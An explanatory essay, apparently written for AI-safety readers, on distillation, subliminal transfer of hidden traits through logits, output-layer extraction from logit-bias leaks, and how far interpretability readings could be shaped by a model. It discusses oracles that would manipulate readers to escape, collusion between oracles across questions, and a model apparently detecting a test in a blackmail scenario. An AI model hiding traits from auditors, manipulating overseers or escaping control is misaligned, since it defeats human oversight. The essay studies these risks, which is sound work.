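An image classifier that recognises a BMW also gives small probabilities to wrong answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the classifier may be many times more likely to mistake the car for a garbage truck than for a carrot, and that such differences show how the network generalises. In *distillation*, a *student* network learns to match the whole probability distribution of a *teacher* network.

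Wrong answers often have probabilities too small to affect training. Both networks therefore run at a temperature $\tau$ above 1, which divides each logit by $\tau$ and makes the probabilities more even. If the teacher then gives class $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, the student's training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. After training, the student's temperature goes back to 1. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second term that rewards the correct answer, usually with a smaller coefficient. They also multiply the first term by $\tau^2$, because a higher temperature shrinks its effect on the student's weights by about that factor.

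Here is an example with three classes and made-up logits:

| Class | Teacher's logit | Probability at $\tau = 1$ | Probability at $\tau = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 78.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 17.5% |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.0006% | 3.9% |

At $\tau = 4$, a student with the same logits as the teacher has a distillation loss of 0.62. A student with the garbage truck and carrot logits swapped has a distillation loss of 0.83. Both assign the same probability to BMW, so they would have the same loss if trained on the correct label alone.

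Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's distributions, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they raised the smaller network's logit for "3" by a constant, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had never seen one in training. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

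The tuned lens learns in a similar way, since each translator is trained to match the model's final distribution. When the teacher is a language model, every position in a text provides a distribution to match. Researchers can choose all the texts in advance and run the teacher on each one only once, so distillation is possible under a rule that bans sampling and fixes the inputs. The resulting student approximates the teacher, and anyone who has it can sample new text, which a fixed pool of texts can't provide. How closely that text resembles the teacher's depends on the student's capacity and on how many logits it learned from.

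### Preferences in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits that have no visible connection to its training data. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the same basic design:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time.
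2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Take the original model, without the instruction, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists.
5. Ask this student what its favourite animal is.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 replies, and the student chose them in 91.1%. A second student, trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction, chose cats in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

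*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues used language models to search the teachers' outputs for the trait, but the models did not find it. Shuffling the numbers within the replies eliminated the effect.

The teachers in these experiments sampled their lists, which a rule against sampling would forbid. A record of the next-token distributions would contain the same signal with less noise, because each number in a list is a draw from one of those distributions. The transfer also does not depend on random draws. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its top token.

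Recorded hidden states can have the same effect. Li, Ying and colleagues trained students to match only a few randomly chosen numbers out of the 3,584 in the teacher's hidden state. Students trained on two to five numbers still chose cats in 50% to 63% of replies, but the rate fell to about 6% with one number.

### Logits that stand for nothing

A simpler experiment by Cloud and colleagues transfers an ability through logits alone. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats it with a small MNIST classifier that has 13 outputs. Ten represent the digits, and the other three, the *auxiliary logits*, don't correspond to any class.

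1. Make two copies of the network with the same random starting weights.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, to recognise digits, using only its ten digit logits.
3. Run the teacher on 60,000 images of random noise.
4. Train the other copy, the student, to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits on these images.
5. Test the student's ten digit logits on real digits.

The student was trained without any digits or labels. Over 100 runs, it still classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

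In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy, but only 9.5% when the student started from different random weights. Accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number of auxiliary logits from one to about ten, then levelled off. Random noise worked better than real images of digits.

They then tested which part of the network has to change. Both kinds of logits depend on the same earlier layers, but each kind has its own output weights. The student did no better than guessing when the researchers trained only the weights for the auxiliary logits, but it reached 73.1% accuracy when they trained only the shared layers. Learning to recognise digits had changed the teacher's shared layers and, incidentally, its auxiliary logits. Learning to reproduce those logits changed the student's shared layers in a similar way.

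### Why the starting weights matter

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, summarises a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved: if teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

One can derive this for a student that minimises squared error. Let $\Delta\theta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights after one small training step. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives that tells how much each recorded output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$. A small step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

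$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's step reduced its error at recognising digits, so a student that moves partly in the same direction also gets better at recognising them. The square is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's training didn't change the recorded outputs.

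The argument holds only if both models have the same $J$. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, so the product can be negative.

The theorem covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee that later steps keep moving towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the direction of each step throughout training. On 78% of steps, matching the auxiliary logits also pushed the student towards better digit recognition, though the average alignment was only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Yet when they removed the component that improved digit recognition from the steps, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before.

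### How a love of cats changes a list of numbers

Language models might associate cats with certain numbers, such as nine because of their nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such associations explain the transfer by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. Noise should weaken learned associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the signal depends largely on accidental connections in the weights, which the student can use because it has the same ones.

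Zur and colleagues suggested a more specific mechanism in 2025, in which the softmax bottleneck links unrelated tokens, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits transfer even without such links. In their experiments, most of the signal came from the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

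Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the student acquires the trait. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns to make a similar shift without the instruction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's hidden states while it generated numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. They also added the corresponding vectors for 16 animals directly to the original model. Four of the vectors never produced a preference for their animal, and preferences for those four animals did not transfer to students either.

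The effect in open language models is fragile. Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues found it with *LoRA*, a method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, but not when they trained all the weights. This limit does not apply to every network, since the digit classifiers showed the effect with all their weights trained. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe got preference rates of almost 100% with the 8-billion-parameter version of that model.

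The transfer also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one set of students with a standard instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The students' preference for wolves reached 97.9% when the test used the same instruction, but was only 0.9% when the instruction called the model Qwen. This makes the transfer unreliable, but an auditor who uses the wrong prompt could also easily miss it.

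Madl found a kind of transfer that doesn't require the same starting weights. He removed a company's name from the distillation loss, so the student wasn't trained on the teacher's probability for it. Averaged over several names, the student's probability for the missing name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its original value. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens with similar rows in the unembedding matrix, often related words, and training on those probabilities was enough to pass on the preference. Deleting a sensitive word from stored logits therefore may not remove the information they carry about it.

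### Recovering the output layer

Stored logits reveal more about the model that produced them than its width. With about as many independent lists of logits as the model is wide, one can calculate $WG$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix. Since

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

this also gives the hidden state $h$ behind every list, though in unknown coordinates. Carlini and colleagues used this approach on commercial models in 2024, and Finlayson and colleagues published similar work that year.

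Hiding the logits does not always prevent this. Some services let users add a number to a token's logit to ban or encourage a word. The smallest addition that makes a token overtake the top one gives the gap between their logits. The only unknown left is a constant shared by all the logits. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered that constant too, using the way computers round large numbers. They extracted the complete output layer of a small model from its token choices alone, up to the same unknown change of coordinates. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the user's number removed the rounding leak in their tests.

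### What providers disclose

The main commercial providers now give outsiders few log-probabilities or none. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists a maximum of 20 tokens per position and says that support for its settings varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series that rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models. OpenAI's reference page still offers the setting that adds a value from −100 to 100 to a token's logit.

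Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* also allows up to 20 tokens, and its entry for this setting lists no exceptions. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why recent models returned no logprobs, and a reply said this was intended for all 3.X models. Google's newer Interactions interface omits the setting as well. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a reply to LossFunctionary says Google simplified the interface to return only the model's single best answer.

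Anthropic lets developers use Claude through OpenAI's SDK. The Chinese version of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty.

These limits do not affect researchers inside a lab or anyone with an open model's weights, who can record every logit.

### Whether a transferred trait is speech

Researchers who store logits should therefore control which models train on them, as well as who reads them. The risk is probably highest for later models a lab builds from the same weights, because they meet the theorem's condition. A few recorded passes are unlikely to matter much, since the experiments with number lists used 10,000 or more examples. Researchers who need only test scores can keep those and delete the logits.

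A preference for cats encoded in a list of numbers is not speech as content, because nobody can read it there. It becomes readable if someone trains a student model on the numbers and asks it about animals. The student then works as a decoder, much as T5 did when it reconstructed prompts. But the student answers in generated text, and it may be a close copy of the model that the lab wanted to keep from generating text.

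A model doesn't compose text when its logits are recorded on fixed inputs, because none of its predictions go back into its input. But a student model trained on those logits can compose text as soon as someone samples from it.

The experiments also give no sign that the teachers were addressing the students. The theorem applies to whatever the teacher learned, whether or not the teacher selected it for its effect on the student. Blank and colleagues added random vectors to teachers' hidden states, and the students learned those too, although the teachers had not chosen them.

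## Whether a model can shape what is read from it

The readings described so far contain plenty of content, but none of the experiments showed a model choosing that content for its effect on a reader. Some supporters of microscope AI have argued that a suitable model couldn't do this. Choosing words for their effect requires some prediction of that effect, which a program that only predicts text may never compute.

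### Predictors that do not model their readers

Steven Byrnes made this argument in the comments under Hubinger's post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In his view, microscope AI is safe because the model doesn't work out the consequences of its own outputs, so it can't manipulate or deceive. A system that helps answer questions can, in principle, work without predicting those consequences, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict where each motor command will take it.

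Next-token training gives this argument some support. Suppose a training text contains "My grandma makes the best apple pie". The sentence is already written, so a model's prediction can't change its next word, and the model would gain nothing by working out how people would react to that prediction. Hubinger replied that he wanted the same property from *myopia*, the idea of building systems that consider only their current task.

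Byrnes also wanted people to build the interface separately from training. Logits don't meet this requirement, because training adjusts them directly. A probe on a middle layer comes closer, since ordinary training never scores what the probe reads.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, thought that a question-answering system needs an incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Ofer objected that people have to train a microscope too. A language model's training rewards useful answers to the question of which word comes next, as with any other question-answering system. It becomes a microscope through how people use it afterwards, and this use can't make up for an unsafe training method.

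### What the argument depends on

Byrnes's argument covers models trained purely to predict. Developers train today's chat models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its outputs achieve, such as a high rating. A rating depends on how a person or a grading program reacts to an answer, so a model that predicts the reaction can get a higher rating. In the same discussion, Olah said he expected a much wider range of accidents from agents trained with reinforcement learning.

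Chat training also changes what a model computes while it reads. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after this training. Both versions read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and wrote "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the Jacobian lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for the earlier version, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the chat model. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it showed "safely" and "safe" for the chat model. The chat model may just be preparing a helpful reply, so these readings aren't evidence of speech as address, but such preparation would go beyond predicting the user's next word.

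Pure prediction may not be safe either. Byrnes considered it an open question whether any safe training procedure exists. He half-jokingly suggested training a model on encrypted data in an underground bunker and cutting the power before digging up the computer, but he wasn't sure even this would be enough.

To shape a reading for the researchers who will see it, a model also needs some information about them. Gurkenglas suggested training a model on something like an abstract game, so that it would learn almost nothing about people. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, since it wouldn't understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease, for example. Internet text gives models a great deal of information about people, and some models can detect tests, as Claude apparently did in the blackmail scenario. But detecting a test takes much less information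 than predicting which instrument someone will use and how they will interpret the reading.

The argument also fails if readings affect the model's later training. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that optimising a model to look right in an interface "may lead to the model fooling us". Training then favours any change that improves the readings, even one that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This doesn't require the model to intend to mislead, because the training process selects readings for their effect on the developers.

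Using readings only to decide which models to release has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose half of a lab's training runs produce a flawed model, and the readings reveal the flaw in nine out of ten of those models. If the lab discards every model it catches and trains a new one, about 9% of the models it releases are still flawed. Flawed models are now much rarer, but the lab can't use the same readings to find the rest, because all of them have clean readings.

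### The counterfactual oracle

Another approach assumes that the model understands its readers perfectly and tries to make this knowledge useless. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs for *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about its reward, would get the highest reward by escaping, and knows at least one answer that would persuade people to release it.

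The *counterfactual oracle* removes the incentive to influence readers, by paying for an answer only if nobody reads it:

1. People ask about a quantity $F$ that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer $o$.
3. With a small probability, an *erasure* occurs, which hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off. Only then do people read the answer.
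5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a score such as $-(F-o)^2$. On average, this score is highest when $o$ is the expected value of $F$. Since the score counts only after an erasure, the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody reads the answer.

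Suppose the erasure probability is 1% and the true value will be 6. Answering 6 gives an expected reward of 0. Answering 60 gives $-0.01 \times 54^2$, or about −29, whatever readers do in response. Manipulating people lowers the oracle's expected reward, because its reward is zero whenever they read its answer.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody has seen it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for the ones people read.

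The design also requires an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first one could then take the effects of the second answer into account. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the designs, raised the further problem that if many similar oracles exist, one might treat its own choice as evidence about what the others have chosen, and so expect a manipulative answer to go along with its release.

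Ordinary next-token training resembles training a counterfactual oracle whose answers are all erased, because the model's predictions can't affect the texts they are scored against. This stops being true once people rate the model's answers or the training data includes texts by people who reacted to its earlier outputs.

### A short list of answers

The *low-bandwidth oracle* still has an incentive to escape, but its output is too restricted for it to do so. People list the permitted answers and make sure that none of them could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no". For more general questions, people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

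A short list limits manipulation because persuading someone usually takes an argument, a threat or an offer, and the oracle has no room for one. It can still influence events through its choice. If it can only name the company whose shares will rise most next week, investors might buy those shares because it named them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

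The limit also has to hold across questions. In one of the paper's examples, people trust messages of up to 5 bits but want an answer with 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they ask for the second, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message. A single oracle can also supply both parts if it optimizes for its total reward over many questions. Each oracle's reward must therefore be *episodic*, meaning it depends only on the current question.

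A reader of the post asked whether this assumes that the AI will "play nice". The reply was that people give the oracle its reward, so they can make that reward episodic and train the oracle on it. This determines what training rewards, but the trained network might still pursue something else.

### How many bits a logit reading gives its reader

A set of logits is far too wide a channel by the standard of the low-bandwidth oracle, though it looks restricted because it contains only numbers and the model can't add to them. The table gives upper limits on channel width for several readings from GPT-2 XL and for the 3,668 four-option questions of the WMDP test.

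| What people see | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| All logits from one position | 25,600 bits |
| The ten top tokens from a lens, at one layer and position | 156 bits |
| The top token at one position | 15.6 bits |
| The answer to one WMDP question | 2 bits |
| The answers to all WMDP questions | 7,336 bits |
| The number of correct WMDP answers | 11.8 bits |
| Whether that number is above a chosen threshold | 1 bit |

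These are capacities, and no experiment shows a model using them to send a message. The 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example are not a measured safety limit. But the table does show that counting the correct answers greatly reduces the information in a logit reading. Two bits per question add up to thousands of bits over a whole test, while the count carries about twelve.

A program has to reduce the logits to the score before anyone looks at them. If a researcher studies the full logits first, reporting only the score doesn't limit what the researcher has seen. The program also has to delete the logits, since another model could learn from a stored copy.

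Microscope AI, by contrast, increases the bandwidth from the model to people and reduces the bandwidth from people to the model, as Gurkenglas put it. Its safety depends on the model's information and goals, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle is designed to be safe even if the model has complete information about its readers. Researchers who print whole tables of lens readings from a model trained on the internet have neither protection.

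### Holding a thought on request

Whether a model could use a wide reading depends on how well it can control its hidden states. Two studies from Anthropic tested this by asking Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about something else.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told models to write a given sentence and to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then compared the hidden states at each token of the sentence with a vector for that word. In every model studied, the hidden states represented the word in both cases, but more strongly when the instruction was to think about it. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text.

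The Jacobian lens gives more detail. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top token at several layers was "orange", and other layers showed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". When the model was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", then switched to the rest of the word "crookedly" in the final layers. An instruction can therefore greatly change the middle-layer readings while the top logits still show only the sentence being copied.

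Claude could also do both tasks at once. When the same instruction included the fruit and the sum, the two mostly appeared at different tokens. The result of the sum was near the top of the readings in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it was the only task.

The model's control over these readings is crude. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the readings almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as just mentioning it, much as people struggle not to think of a white bear when told not to. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task worked better but did not remove it entirely.

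To study these failures, Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept reached the top five tokens at some point in nearly every trial. Other words appeared as well:

| Word in the top five | Chat model, told not to think | Base model, told not to think | Either model, told to think |
|---|---|---|---|
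| "fail" and related words | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

The base model is the same model before chat training. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the chat model may notice its failure. They are cautious because the instruction itself might bring up these words even when the model succeeds.

Both models copied every sentence perfectly, so one pass over the finished text should give the same readings. A rule against sampling would not prevent this kind of control.

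Another experiment tested how much of the hidden state an instruction can change. When Claude read JavaScript code and was told to imagine it was Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens readings. Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe that detects Python code from the part of the hidden state the lens does not cover. Real Python code strongly affected this probe's output, but the instruction barely did. They got the same result for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The lens therefore reads the part of the hidden state that instructions affect most, and researchers who distrust a lens reading could check it against a probe on the rest.

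### Noticing an injected concept

A model that could sense its own hidden states would be better placed to adjust them. Lindsey tested this with concept injection, the method behind the introspection results mentioned earlier:

1. Record the hidden state after "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
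3. Add the vector to the hidden states at one layer.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before or while naming the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported one. The vectors did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so a general bias toward saying yes does not explain the reports.

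Success depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Training also mattered, since base models often reported injections that had not happened and did no better than chance overall. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms and moderate detection rates, which were highest when the model answered as a trained assistant.

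In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states before that word, Opus 4.1 more often answered that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. The model apparently used its earlier hidden states to answer, but its account of them was easy to manipulate.

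Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show models monitoring their own states. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the original effect, often reported injections on these trials too. When the models could also answer "textual manipulation", Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better.

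*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports a related weakness in open models. They can often detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept, and then tend to guess common, concrete words. A model with only this ability could detect that its state was odd but could not predict what a lens would show.

Experiments on control have a similar problem. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to raise or lower a measure of their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues showed that the labels in those examples could largely be predicted from the meaning of the sentences. The models may therefore have been changing the topic of their text, which in turn changed their hidden states. Lindsey acknowledges a similar limitation in the aquarium experiment, though its prompt made clear that the model did not have to write anything about the word.

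### Obeying an instruction and influencing a reader

In all the experiments on control, people told the model what to represent. When "orange" appears because the prompt asked for citrus fruits, the reading reflects the researcher's choice. It would count as speech addressed to someone only if the model itself chose the concept because of how that person would react to seeing it.

One version of the aquarium experiment comes slightly closer, because it gave the model a stated reason to produce a certain hidden state. Instead of an instruction, the prompt contained a condition such as "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", and the results were very similar. But the prompt still named the word, and the model did not have to persuade a reader of anything. Lindsey suspects that models follow instructions to think about a topic using the same mechanism they learned for requests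 to talk about one.

The failures to suppress a thought are mildly reassuring, since a model that can't keep the Golden Gate Bridge out of its hidden states probably can't control them very precisely. But these experiments tested how well models from 2025 follow instructions in a prompt, and training could produce much finer control.

A very capable model might still come to shape its logits and hidden states to influence whoever reads them. People can secure a narrow numerical interface against this without knowing whether it has happened. They fix the inputs in advance, have a program reduce the logits to one answer from a short list, delete everything else, and keep the results out of later training. The reader then sees only one of four letters, or whether a score passed a threshold, whatever the hidden states contain.

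Narrowing the channel protects readers from a persuasive message but not from a wrong answer, because one bit is enough to report a dangerous model as safe. A low-bandwidth oracle has an incentive to answer correctly because people later check its answer and reward it if it was right. A language model that runs once over a fixed test has no such incentive, so researchers need other evidence before they rely on the result.
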